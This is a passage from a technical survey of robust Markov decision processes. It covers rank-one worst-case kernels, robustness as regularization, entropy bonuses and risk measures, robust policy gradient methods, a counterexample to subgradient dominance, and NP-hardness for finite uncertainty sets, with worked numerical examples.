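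The method starts by dividing the radius among the state-action pairs. Let b(s, a) be the amount for each pair, where the L_p norm of b is at most β. Each division gives an sa-rectangular set, and together these sets make up the ball. For a given division, the worst kernel shifts every row in the same direction k, by an amount b(s, a). A formula for inverting a matrix after such a change then gives the robust value of a policy:

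robust value = nominal value − max over b and k of [ γ × ⟨d, b⟩ × ⟨k, V⟩ / (1 + γ × ⟨k, V_b⟩) ]

The angle brackets denote sums of products. V is the policy's nominal value function, d is its nominal occupancy measure, and V_b is the value function it would have if b were the reward. The term ⟨d, b⟩ is large when the adversary puts its budget where the policy often goes, and ⟨k, V⟩ is the loss in next value per unit of budget. The denominator accounts for how the changed kernel alters later visits.

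Binary search can find the maximum. To test whether the penalty is at least λ, the algorithm checks whether the numerator minus λ times the denominator can reach zero. Each test requires maximizing the norm of a matrix times b over all nonnegative b in a ball. This subproblem is NP-hard for general matrices, and Kumar and colleagues solve it only approximately. For p = 2, their method guarantees at least half of the squared maximum, or about 71% of the maximum. An underestimate makes the penalty too small and the computed robust value too high, so the output is not a guaranteed lower bound on worst-case performance.

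Kumar and colleagues proved the formula but did not prove that it can be evaluated in polynomial time. They argue that the 2013 hardness proof does not apply because it needs many linear constraints, while a ball has only one. Even if they are right, the problem may still be hard.

On subproblems with 100 variables, the approximation reached 16.44 in about a millisecond, while a general-purpose optimizer reached 17.19 in 0.28 seconds. In tests of the full method with eight actions, binary search found much larger penalties than random sampling did in the same time. The general-purpose optimizer did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at poor solutions. The tests did not measure how close any of the methods came to the true worst case.

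### Searching for the worst kernel

Li and colleagues search for the worst kernel directly. They describe the kernel with q uncertain parameters, which may be far fewer than its transition probabilities. At each step, their Langevin algorithm moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the policy's return, adds random noise, and projects the result back into the uncertainty set. The noise lets the search escape local minima. With little noise and enough steps, the parameters spend most of their time near the global minimum.

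They proved that the expected return under the final kernel comes within any chosen ε of the robust value. Their bound on the number of steps is exponential in a power of q greater than 1 and grows faster than 1/ε⁴. It also contains unspecified constants, so a user cannot calculate from it when to stop. In their experiments on rectangular sets, the algorithm's running time was competitive with that of other gradient methods. If only one or two parameters are uncertain, a planner can instead evaluate the policy on a fine grid and bound the error between grid points.

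Their faster method approximates the return by a linear function around the current kernel, finds the kernel in the set that minimizes this function, and moves part of the way toward it. It stops within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², with an error of at most

D × (2ε + Δ)

Here Δ is the largest further reduction that the rectangular hull would allow in any of these linear problems, and D is the largest ratio between a state's visit frequencies under any two kernels in the hull. The proof assumes that under every kernel in the hull, the process can reach every state from every other. Δ is zero for an s-rectangular set, and the method then finds the global minimum, but Δ can be so large for a strongly coupled set that the bound is useless.

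A policy's value under any kernel that a search finds is an upper bound on its robust value, and its worst-case value over the rectangular hull is a lower bound. If the two are close, the planner has a useful guarantee without computing the robust value exactly. In the example with states A and B, the hull gives a lower bound of −0.25 for the policy that bets half the time. Every kernel in the coupled set gives that policy a value of 0.25, so even a perfect search would leave a gap of 0.5.

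## Robustness as regularization, and where the equivalence stops

Regularization adds a penalty to an objective so that the solution depends less on errors in the data. In the previous section's example, with a known kernel and an L2 ball of possible rewards, the worst-case return is the nominal return minus a penalty on concentrated visits. When a formula like this exists, the planner can skip the inner minimization and solve something close to an ordinary MDP. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already use such penalties, mostly to encourage exploration or stabilize training, so they may also provide some robustness.

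### Uncertain rewards

Suppose the kernel is known and the true reward of action a in state s is r(a) + δ(a), where the vector of errors δ lies in some set. In that state, a policy with action probabilities π(a) has a worst-case expected reward of

Σ π(a) × r(a) − max over δ of [ −Σ π(a) × δ(a) ]

The maximum of a linear function over a set is called the set's support function. If the set is an L_p ball of radius α, Hölder's inequality caps the maximum at α‖π‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ‖π‖_q is the L_q norm of the action probabilities. Some error vector in the ball reaches the cap, so

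worst expected reward = Σ π(a) × r(a) − α‖π‖_q

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proved that subtracting this penalty in every state's Bellman update gives the policy's robust value. For an L2 ball, the norm is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for an even mix of two actions, so randomizing reduces the penalty. For an L-infinity ball, where each reward can be wrong independently, the norm is 1 for every policy, so randomizing does not reduce the penalty.

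### Uncertain transitions

Now let the kernel be uncertain. As before, z(s′) is the value of moving to state s′ and p̄ is the nominal distribution. The adversary adds an error δ(s′) to each probability, and the errors must sum to zero because probabilities sum to one. Subtracting a constant ω from every value therefore leaves Σ δ(s′) × z(s′) unchanged, and Hölder's inequality gives

Σ δ(s′) × z(s′) = Σ δ(s′) × (z(s′) − ω) ≥ −β‖z − ω‖_q

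for an L_p ball of radius β. The inequality holds for every ω, and by convex duality the best choice makes it exact:

worst case = Σ p̄(s′) × z(s′) − β × κ_q(z), where κ_q(z) = min over ω of ‖z − ω‖_q

The spread κ_q(z) is the distance from the values to the nearest constant vector. It is zero when all next states have the same value, so an error in the kernel does not change the expected next-state value.

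For the running example, with values (10, 6, 0) and probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the nearest constant in the L2 norm is the plain average, 5.33. The deviations are 4.67, 0.67 and −5.33, and the square root of their summed squares is 7.12. A radius of 0.1 therefore lowers the mean from 6.8 to about 6.09. The worst distribution is (0.434, 0.291, 0.275).

| Ball | Spread | Spread of (10, 6, 0) | Radius | Worst mean |
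| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Half the range | 5 | 0.2 | 5.80 |
| L2 | Root of the summed squared deviations from the average | 7.12 | 0.1 | 6.09 |
| L-infinity | Summed absolute deviations from the median | 10 | 0.1 | 5.80 |

The L1 and L-infinity results agree with the greedy methods described earlier. The L2 formula resembles the one for chi-square balls, but it weights all next states equally, while the chi-square formula weights them by their nominal probabilities.

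If rewards do not depend on the next state, the penalty becomes γβκ_q(V), and the planner needs to compute the spread only once per round. In the machine example, the robust value of a broken machine is 8.61 below that of a working one, so the penalty is 0.9 × 0.3 × 8.61 = 2.33 per step of hard running and 0.39 per step of gentle running. The difference is larger than the extra reward of 1 for running hard. Because the penalty depends on the robust values, the planner cannot compute it in advance from the nominal solution and has to update it along with the values.

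### When the ball leaves the simplex

The derivation required the probabilities to sum to one but allowed them to be negative. The formula is guaranteed to be exact if the whole ball lies inside the probability simplex, the set of valid distributions. In the example, that requires an L2 radius of at most 0.245. For these values the formula stays exact up to a radius of 0.76, because the worst distribution has no negative entries until then. At a radius of 1 it gives −0.32, although no outcome is worth less than 0. Any error is pessimistic, because allowing negative probabilities only gives the adversary more options.

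Impossible transitions can make the formula wrong at any radius. If a fourth outcome worth 20 is added with a nominal probability of zero, the true worst case at an L2 radius of 0.1 is still 6.09, because the adversary gains nothing by making a good outcome more likely. But the formula now gives 5.34, because the fourth value increases the spread and the calculation subtracts 0.076 from a probability that was already zero. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by requiring the error to be zero for every impossible transition. The spread is then computed over only the reachable next states, so it can differ from one state to another.

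### Twice-regularized MDPs

Derman, Geist and Mannor combined the two penalties in what they call a twice-regularized, or R², MDP. Its Bellman update for a policy subtracts

‖π‖ × (α + γβ‖V‖)

from the nominal update in each state, with L2 norms throughout. It regularizes both the policy and the value function. The set is s-rectangular, because all the actions in a state share the radii α and β.

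This penalty uses the norm of V instead of the spread in the derivation above because Derman and colleagues did not require the errors in the kernel to sum to zero. In the running example, their version gives 6.8 − 0.1 × 11.66 = 5.63 instead of 6.09, and the "distribution" that produces this number sums to only 0.86. If we add 100 to every value, the three outcomes are worth 110, 106 and 100, but the norm formula gives 88.5, which is lower than the worst outcome. The formula with the spread gives 106.09, exactly 100 more than before. Kumar and colleagues pointed out the missing condition and corrected the penalty.

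The norm also makes the theory more restrictive. Changing each value by up to d can change the penalty by as much as γβ√S × d, where S is the number of states, so the update is guaranteed to be a contraction only if β is below (1 − γ)/(γ√S). With 100 states, that limit is 0.011 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.001 at 0.99. The spread needs no such limit as long as the ball stays inside the simplex, because the update is then an ordinary robust Bellman update, which contracts by a factor of γ.

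A second limit on the radius in the 2021 paper ensures that a higher value at the next state never lowers the value of the current one. The limit is the minimum of uᵀPv over nonnegative vectors u and v of length 1, where P holds the nominal transition probabilities out of the state. This minimum is the smallest of those probabilities, although Derman and colleagues wrote that its interpretation was unclear. The entries of each vector sum to at least 1, so the product cannot be smaller than that probability, and it equals that probability when u and v put all their weight on the corresponding action and next state. If any transition out of a state has probability zero, the radius in that state must therefore be zero. In an ordinary grid world, where the agent can move only to neighboring cells, this happens in every state.

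On a five-by-five grid, evaluating a policy took 0.008 seconds without robustness, 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds when a numerical optimizer solved each inner minimization. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and about 100 seconds with the optimizer. These times show how slow general-purpose optimizers are, but the comparison did not include the specialized methods of Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, which also avoid such optimizers and need no limit on the radius.

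### Which actions the robust policy uses

With an s-rectangular ball, the planner must still choose the action probabilities that maximize Σ π(a) × Q(a) − σ‖π‖_q. Here Q(a) is the nominal value of action a followed by robust-optimal play, and σ = α + γβκ_q(V). Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that the best achievable value v is the number at which the actions' margins over v have an L_p norm of exactly σ:

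[ Σ (Q(a) − v)^p ]^(1/p) = σ, summing only over actions with Q(a) above v

The policy ignores every action at or below the threshold v and picks each of the others with probability proportional to (Q(a) − v)^(p−1).

Take three actions with values 10, 9 and 5, and let σ be 2. For an L2 ball, v is 8.18. The first two values exceed v by 1.82 and 0.82, so the policy picks those actions with probabilities 0.69 and 0.31 and never picks the third. For an L1 ball, the policy picks the first two actions with probability 0.5 each, and v is 8.5. For an L-infinity ball, the policy always picks the first action, and v is 8.

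The L1 and L-infinity cases have closed formulas, the L2 case takes a short loop over the sorted actions, and other values of p take a binary search. These are the running times of value iteration as multiples of the time for an ordinary MDP:

| States and actions | L1, sa-rectangular, linear programming | L1, sa-rectangular, formula | L1, s-rectangular, linear programming | L1, s-rectangular, formula | L2, s-rectangular, formula |
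| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 10 | 1,438 | 1.7 | 72,625 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 50 and 10 | 6,622 | 1.5 | 4,904,004 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 and 20 | 16,714 | 1.4 | not available | 1.1 | 2.1 |

With an L10 ball, which requires the binary search, the s-rectangular method took 41 times as long as solving an ordinary MDP on the largest problem. For the common norms, robustness adds almost no computation time if the radius is small enough. With a larger radius, planning requires the sorting and bisection methods described earlier, which keep the probabilities nonnegative.

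### What an entropy bonus protects against

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds τH(π) to the reward at every step, where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the action probabilities and τ is a weight called the temperature. Users had long noticed that the resulting policies cope well with disturbances. This is partly because adding the bonus is exactly equivalent to optimizing against the worst reward function in a certain uncertainty set.

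For any numbers δ(a), a standard inequality gives

Σ π(a) × δ(a) + τH(π) ≤ τ × log Σ exp(δ(a)/τ)

Suppose the adversary may lower each reward by δ(a), where a negative δ(a) raises the reward, as long as Σ exp(δ(a)/τ) is at most 1. The right-hand side is then at most zero, so the adversary can't push the expected reward below Σ π(a) × r(a) + τH(π). It reaches this bound by choosing δ(a) = τ log π(a). The entropy-regularized reward is therefore the worst-case expected reward over this set.

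The set is unusual in that the adversary can only raise rewards, because each term exp(δ(a)/τ) must be at most 1. It also excludes the nominal reward, and Eysenbach and Levine (2021) acknowledge in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Their plots suggest that a higher temperature shrinks the set.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) resolves both oddities by penalizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform policy instead. When every state has the same number of actions A, this only subtracts the constant τ log A from each step's reward, so the optimal policy stays the same. The adversary must now keep the average of exp(δ(a)/τ) over the actions at or below 1. The set of rewards this allows contains the nominal reward and grows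 with the temperature τ.

With rewards of 10 and 9 and a temperature τ of 1, the optimal policy is a softmax, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ). It picks the first action with probability 0.73 and guarantees an expected reward of 9.62. Under the worst rewards, both actions earn 9.62, so the planner gains nothing by switching. Always picking the first action would guarantee only 9.31 over the same set, because the adversary can lower the first reward by any amount less than log 2, or about 0.69, but only by raising the second.

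Other papers describe different sets with the same worst case. Eysenbach and Levine limit the adversary's total change over a trajectory, which lets it concentrate its changes in a few states. Their set depends on which states the policy visits. The sets of Derman and colleagues also depend on the policy, and are smaller than the set of Brekelmans and colleagues. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) note that a larger set may make an approximate solver's solution more cautious.

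In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) tested the idea by training soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm, on altered rewards and measuring its performance on the true ones. In a simulated running task, a moderate entropy bonus did better than none, but raising its weight to 2.5 made performance worse.

### Entropy and changed dynamics

The result for uncertain kernels is weaker. Suppose an episode lasts T steps and all rewards are positive. Write p for the training dynamics and p̃ for the changed ones. Jensen's inequality gives

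log(return under p̃ / T) ≥ average log reward under p − expected total of log(p/p̃)

where both terms on the right are expectations over episodes under p. To bring in the policy's entropy, Eysenbach and Levine measure the change in a particular way. At each visited state they add up p/p̃ over all actions and next states and take the logarithm. They allow every p̃ for which the expected total of these logarithms is at most ε. The inequality from the reward case then gives

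log(return under p̃ / T) ≥ J − ε

Here J is the maximum-entropy objective at temperature 1 for a pessimistic reward, which is (log r)/T plus the entropy of the next state.

Eysenbach and Levine state the bound without the −ε, and in that form it is false. With a single state, two equally likely actions and a reward of 1 at each of ten steps, the total reward is 10, or 16.9 with the entropy bonus, but their inequality implies a total of at least 10 × 2^10 = 10,240. Here ε is 10 log 2, and subtracting it gives the correct value of 10.

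Even with the correction, the bound is hard to use. It applies to a policy trained on the pessimistic reward rather than the original one, and computing that reward requires knowing how random the dynamics are in each state. The planner also doesn't choose ε, which Eysenbach and Levine define by a formula that includes the policy's entropy. That entropy cancels out of the bound. A more random policy is therefore protected against a larger set of dynamics, but its guaranteed return is no higher.

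In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal and then faced an obstacle that was absent in training. The deterministic policy from standard training always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got around it. The theorem does not cover this test, because a solid obstacle makes some transitions impossible, which makes p/p̃ infinite. The benefit came from the variety of routes, and across the experiments it appeared only with relatively large entropy weights.

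### Choosing the set first

A robust planner starts from a set that describes what is in doubt, whereas an entropy bonus determines its own set. Suppose the first reward in the two-action example could be anywhere from 8 to 12, while the second is certainly 9. The robust choice is the second action, which guarantees 9. Raising the temperature makes a softmax policy based on the nominal rewards more random, but at every temperature it still picks the first action at least half the time, so it earns at most 8.5 on average when the first reward is 8.

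The same thing happens with transitions. In the machine example, running hard has the higher nominal value but the less reliable estimate. A planner that penalizes divergence from the uniform policy still runs the machine hard at least half the time, however large the penalty. Its robust value is at most 79.0, compared with 86.1 for always running gently. This penalty depends only on the action probabilities, so it doesn't account for which estimates are doubtful. Penalties derived from an uncertainty set do, through the radii and the spread of the values.

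### Risk measures as worst cases

The duality between penalties and adversaries also connects robustness to aversion to risk. A risk measure turns a random return into a single score. It is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- a return that is never worse than another never scores lower
- adding a certain amount to the return adds the same amount to the score
- doubling the return doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor
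- a weighted average of two returns scores at least the weighted average of their scores

Grand-Clément explains that, with finitely many outcomes, every coherent risk measure equals the worst-case mean over some closed, convex set of distributions. The L2 formula with a radius of 1 is not such a worst-case mean. As a result, it values the gamble (10, 6, 0) at −0.32 and a certain return of 0 at 0, although the gamble never pays less than 0.

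Conditional value at risk, a common coherent risk measure, is the average of the worst fraction λ of outcomes. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/λ times its nominal probability. For λ = 0.5, the worst half of the running example consists of the outcome 0 with probability 0.2 and the outcome 6 with probability 0.3, which gives an average of 3.6.

The calculation for Kullback-Leibler balls charged the adversary a price λ per unit of divergence. With the charge alone and no limit on the divergence, the worst case is

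−λ × log Σ p̄(s′) × exp(−z(s′)/λ)

This is the entropic risk measure, the certain amount that someone with the exponential utility function −exp(−z/λ) would accept in place of the gamble. In the example, λ = 12.9 gives 6.19. The divergence here penalizes the adversary's changes to the kernel, whereas maximum-entropy learning uses the same divergence to penalize the planner's choice of actions.

In a problem with many steps, the result depends on when the planner applies the risk measure. Applying a coherent measure to the next value at every step gives an sa-rectangular robust MDP, which dynamic programming can solve. Applying it once to the total return usually gives a coupled set, in which the adversary's choices can also depend on the history. Suppose two fair coins each pay 1 or 0, and the risk measure is conditional value at risk with λ = 0.5. Applied to the total, the measure gives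 0.5. Applied after each coin, it gives 0, because the adversary can double the probability of a 0 on each coin, from 0.5 to 1. Over ten steps, the adversary can multiply the probability of a trajectory by up to 1,024 when the measure applies at every step, compared with 2 when it applies to the total.

The step-by-step score can therefore depend on when the planner learns each result, even if the distribution of the total stays the same. Grand-Clément notes that, under fairly general assumptions, only the entropic risk measure and its two limits, the plain mean and the worst outcome, avoid this dependence over a finite horizon without discounting. The entropic measure avoids it because the divergence between two distributions over trajectories is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Risk-sensitive control of linear systems uses the same exponential criterion.

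## Policy gradient methods and when they reach the optimum

Dynamic programming computes a value for every state and needs a rectangular uncertainty set. Policy gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, in small steps that raise the return. Practitioners use them to train neural-network policies for problems with too many states to list. They also seem well suited to coupled sets, because each step requires only a worst model for the current policy. If the set consists of two simulators, the planner can run the policy in both and see which gives the lower return.

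A policy gradient method takes small steps, so it can end at a policy that is better than all nearby policies but far from the best. For several years, researchers accepted an incorrect proof that this cannot happen in a robust MDP.

### The gradient under the worst model

In an ordinary MDP, the derivative of the return with respect to the action probability π(a | s) is d(s) × Q(s, a). Here d(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s, and Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in s and then following the policy.

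The robust value of a policy π is its return R(π, P) under its worst kernel P. If a nearby policy π′ has worst kernel P′, moving from π to π′ changes the robust value by R(π′, P′) − R(π, P). This change is at most R(π′, P) − R(π, P), because P′ is the worst kernel for π′, and at least R(π′, P′) − R(π, P′), because P is the worst kernel for π. Each bound is a change in return under one fixed kernel. If π has only one worst kernel, P′ approaches P as π′ approaches π, and both bounds give the ordinary gradient under P. By this result, known as Danskin's theorem, the planner can find the worst kernel, treat it as fixed and take an ordinary gradient step.

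In the machine example, suppose a policy runs the machine hard half the time. Shifting probability toward hard running raises the return at a rate of 1.7 per unit of probability under the nominal model, but lowers it at a rate of 12.4 under the worst kernel. The robust gradient therefore points toward gentle running.

When several kernels tie for worst, the robust value has a kink and no single gradient. Papers on this subject usually minimize costs and call any weighted average of the tied kernels' gradients a subgradient. For the shop with an uncertain chance q of a busy day, the robust daily profit has a kink where the shop orders small with probability 2/3. Above 2/3, the adversary sets q to 0.6, and each further unit of probability on the small order lowers the profit by 3.2. Below 2/3, the adversary sets q to 0.2, and each further unit raises the profit by 1.6. At 2/3 every q ties,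 and the subgradients run from −3.2 to 1.6. This range includes zero, so the policy is stationary, and here it is also optimal.

### Two nested loops

In *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022) turned this into a two-loop algorithm. The inner loop finds a kernel whose return is within some tolerance of the worst. The outer loop takes a gradient step under that kernel and projects the result back onto valid action probabilities. The tolerance shrinks by at least a factor of γ each round, as in partial policy iteration.

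For a rectangular set, the inner loop can be robust value iteration or gradient descent on the kernel, where the derivative for each transition probability is d(s) × π(a | s) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)). If the set is also convex, gradient descent takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within ε of the worst return. For large problems, the algorithm can restrict the kernels to the exponentially tilted form that is worst for Kullback-Leibler balls, and replace the value function in that form with a weighted sum of state features.

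Wang and colleagues claimed that, for any compact uncertainty set, the outer loop comes within ε of the optimum after on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many steps, whereas ordinary policy gradient takes about twice as many and value iteration at a discount factor of 0.9 takes seven more rounds. This makes the method attractive mainly where dynamic programming is impractical.

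A single-loop method alternates between policy and kernel updates. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) claims the same 1/ε⁴ rate and reports that the method converged faster and more steadily than the double loop in tests.

### A closed form for norm balls

The inner loop is unnecessary for rectangular L_p balls that stay inside the probability simplex. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the worst kernel then has the same form as for a single ball around the whole kernel:

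P(s′ | s, a) = P̄(s′ | s, a) − b(s, a) × k(s′)

where P̄ is the nominal kernel. The direction k depends only on the policy's robust values. For an L2 ball, it is each state's value minus the average, scaled to length 1. The amount b(s, a) is the radius for an sa-rectangular set. For an s-rectangular set it also depends on the action probabilities, since the adversary spends more of its budget on the actions that the policy favors.

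A change of this form is called rank-one, and it gives the new visit frequencies by a short formula:

d = d̄ − [ γ × ⟨d̄, b⟩ / (1 + γ × ⟨k, V_b⟩) ] × d_k

Here b(s) is the average of b(s, a) under the policy, V_b is the nominal value function with b as the reward, and d̄ holds the nominal visits. Replacing the starting distribution with k, whose entries may be negative, turns d̄ into d_k.

The machine's worst kernel also has this form. For the policy that always runs the machine hard, b is 0.3 in the working state and 0 in the broken one, and k is (1, −1). The nominal visits are 9.17 and 0.83, the factor in brackets is 1.99, and d_k is (0.92, −0.92). The formula gives 7.35 visits to the working state and 2.65 to the broken one. With a reward of 10 per working step, this gives the robust value of 73.5 found earlier.

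With S states and A actions, computing a gradient takes on the order of S²A log(1/ε) operations, the same as without robustness. General convex optimization needs S⁴A log(1/ε) for sa-rectangular sets and S⁴A³ log(1/ε) for s-rectangular ones. Kumar and colleagues measured gradient updates about a hundred times faster than earlier robust ones. They made only the individual steps faster, and relied on the theorem of Wang and colleagues for the claim that the steps lead to the optimum.

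### Methods for sa-rectangular sets

Two other methods avoid that theorem. *Robust Policy Mirror Descent for Controlling Uncertain Markov Decision Process* (Li, Zhao and Lan, 2022) replaces the projected step with mirror descent, which in its usual form multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ(s, a)) and rescales, where Q is the robust action value and η is the step size. A very large η puts almost all the probability on the best action, so the method approaches policy iteration. It needs on the order of log(1/ε) steps with one schedule of growing step sizes and 1/ε with another. The proof requires an sa-rectangular set.

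*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022) treats contamination sets, where the worst case depends on the lowest value of any state. This minimum is not smooth, so Wang and Zou replace it with the smooth function −(1/σ) log Σ exp(−σV(s)), which differs from it by at most (log S)/σ. A larger σ reduces this error but makes the function bend more sharply, which requires smaller steps. Balancing the two effects gives on the order of 1/ε³ steps. A planner who knows the nominal model does not need this method, because the contamination problem is an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor.

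### When a stationary policy is optimal

The return is not concave in the policy, even in an ordinary MDP, so a zero gradient does not automatically mean that a policy is optimal. Policy gradient still works there because of a property called gradient dominance. Write g for the gradient at π and π* for an optimal policy. Then

R(π*) − R(π) ≤ D × max over policies π′ of Σ g(s, a) × (π′(a | s) − π(a | s))

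The maximum is the largest gain under the linear approximation given by the gradient, and it equals the sum over states of d(s) times the advantage of the best action over the current policy. The gap on the left is at most the same sum with the optimal policy's visits in place of d(s). If the process starts in state s with probability μ(s), any policy makes at least μ(s) and at most 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits to s. The second sum is therefore at most D = 1/((1 − γ) × min μ(s)) times the first, so the gap is zero whenever the maximum is zero. Every state must have a positive starting probability, since otherwise the policy might never visit the state where it could improve.

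Subgradient dominance is the same inequality for the robust value, where g is the subgradient with the smallest predicted gain. The robust cost is a maximum of smooth functions, and T subgradient steps on such a function come close to a nearly stationary point, with an error that shrinks like T^(−1/4). Subgradient dominance would turn this bound into the 1/ε⁴ rate.

Wang and colleagues claimed a version of this property for every compact set. Toshinori Kitamura and coauthors published another proof in 2025, and several other papers accepted the result, including *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) and the work of Li, Kuhn and Sutter on coupled sets. In April 2026, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues showed in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that the claim is false.

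The original proof bounded a nonnegative gap by a nonpositive quantity. Kitamura's 2025 proof had a subtler error. It showed that each tied kernel's gradient gives a direction of improvement whenever the policy is not optimal, then assumed that the same holds for averages of those gradients. That assumption can fail because gradients can cancel when averaged, as slopes of 1 and −1 do.

### A bad policy that gradient descent cannot leave

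The counterexample has a left state, a right state and a toll state. Leaving the toll state costs 1, and everything else is free. The uncertainty set contains two kernels, which are mirror images:

| State | Action | Next state, kernel 1 | Next state, kernel 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Safe | Left | Right |
| Left | Risky | Toll | Left |
| Right | Safe | Left | Right |
| Right | Risky | Right | Toll |
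| Toll | Either | Right | Left |

The process starts on the left or the right with probability 0.45 each and in the toll state with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9. Always playing safe never leads to the toll state, so the only cost is the 0.1 that every policy incurs at the start.

Now suppose the policy always plays risky. Under kernel 1, a process that starts on the left moves to the toll state, incurs the toll once, and then stays on the right forever. The cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505, and by symmetry it is the same under kernel 2.

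Moving a small probability x to the safe action on the left, and y on the right, changes the cost by about

- −0.04x + 7.33y under kernel 1
- 7.33x − 0.04y under kernel 2

Under kernel 1, choosing the safe action in the left state only delays the cost by a step, which saves little. Choosing it in the right state raises the total cost substantially, because the process leaves a state where it could have stayed at no cost. Kernel 2 reverses the roles of the two states. Any small change to the risky policy therefore raises the larger of its costs under the two kernels, so the policy is a strict local minimum.

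To reach the optimum, the planner has to change both states by a lot. These are the worst-case costs when the policy plays safe with the same probability in both:

| Probability of playing safe | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case cost | 0.505 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

Kitamura and colleagues proved that subgradient descent with a small enough step size η, started at the risky policy, never moves any action probability more than 3η from its starting value. A step that improves the policy under one kernel makes the other kernel the worst case, and the next step reverses the change.

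Dynamic programming on the sa-rectangular hull easily finds the optimum, because always playing safe avoids the toll even if the adversary can pick a kernel separately for every state and action.

### Finite sets can be hard for any algorithm

No efficient method works for other finite sets unless P = NP. Evaluating a policy is easy, because the planner can solve one system of linear equations per kernel, but Ou and Bi proved that finding an exactly optimal policy is NP-hard. Kitamura and colleagues later proved that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard.

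The reduction starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause lists three variables with a value for each, and is satisfied if at least one variable has its listed value. In the robust MDP, each variable is a state with the actions "true" and "false", and each clause has its own kernel. Under that kernel, the process moves from the start to a state for the clause, where the policy picks one of the three variables, and then to that variable's state. If the action there matches the value listed in the clause, the cost is 0 at every step from then on. Otherwise, it is 1 at every step.

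A satisfying assignment gives a policy that has zero cost under every kernel. If there is no such assignment, take any policy and set each variable to the value the policy picks more often. Some clause fails under this assignment, so under that clause's kernel the policy picks a wrong action at least half the time, whichever of the clause's variables the process reaches. The cost is then at least 0.5γ³/(1 − γ), or 3.6 at a discount factor of 0.9, where the worst possible cost is 7.3. Any algorithm that guarantees an error below this lower bound would solve 3-SAT.

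The proof depends on the policy having no memory, because a policy with memory could identify the kernel from the clause state it had passed through and always pick a matching action.

### Two conditions that restore the guarantee

Both conditions prevent the tied kernels from pulling in opposite directions. Given a positive starting probability for every state, Kitamura and colleagues proved that subgradient dominance holds if either of these is true for every policy:

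- There is only one worst kernel. The costs may still be uncertain, even with a coupled set.
- One of the worst models gives every state-action pair at least as high a cost as any other worst model does.

An ordinary MDP with a known kernel and uncertain rewards meets the first condition. So does a problem in which the adversary is penalized for departing from the nominal kernel, if the penalty is curved enough to make the worst-case kernel unique. Adding such a penalty also works for some coupled uncertainty sets, but it changes the objective.

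Sa-rectangular sets meet the second condition because the adversary can choose one model that makes every action as bad as possible. An action that improves the policy under that model then improves it under all the worst models. The factor sets described earlier also meet this condition when costs do not depend on the next state.

In these cases the 1/ε⁴ rate is correct. The proven bound on the number of steps also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)^18, which is 10^18 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the bound is not useful for estimating actual running times.

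S-rectangular sets generally meet neither condition. At the shop's optimal mix, every q is a worst case, but the small order is better under some values of q and the large order under others. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that subgradient dominance holds for these sets anyway, and they prove it for one small example that meets neither condition. Wang and colleagues' method converged to the optimum on the random s-rectangular problems they tested. No proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since.

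If the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular, a planner can check how close the final policy is to optimal instead of relying on the conjecture. The check applies one full robust Bellman update to the policy's robust values. If no state's value improves by more than c, the policy is within c/(1 − γ) of the optimum.

Similar methods exist for systems that change continuously. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) describe the motion by a differential equation with a nominal part and an uncertain part that the adversary controls. Their double-loop method shrinks the error geometrically with exact gradients and needs about 1/ε² samples with sampled gradients. They note the counterexample but rely on separate dominance conditions for the policy and the adversary, which they derive from assumptions about the smoothness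 of the policy, the dynamics and the costs. They also limit how much the kernel may change between the adversary's updates. The guarantee depends on these assumptions, so a user would have to check them for each system.

### Adding constraints

A robust constrained MDP has several reward or cost functions. The planner maximizes the worst-case return for one of them while keeping the worst-case value of each of the others within a limit. For example, a delivery robot might have to finish quickly while keeping its expected number of collisions below a limit under every plausible model.

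Without model uncertainty, the standard method for constrained problems adds a weighted penalty for violating each constraint and adjusts the weights until the constraints hold. This works because of strong duality, which means that with the right weights, the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to strong duality for robust problems.

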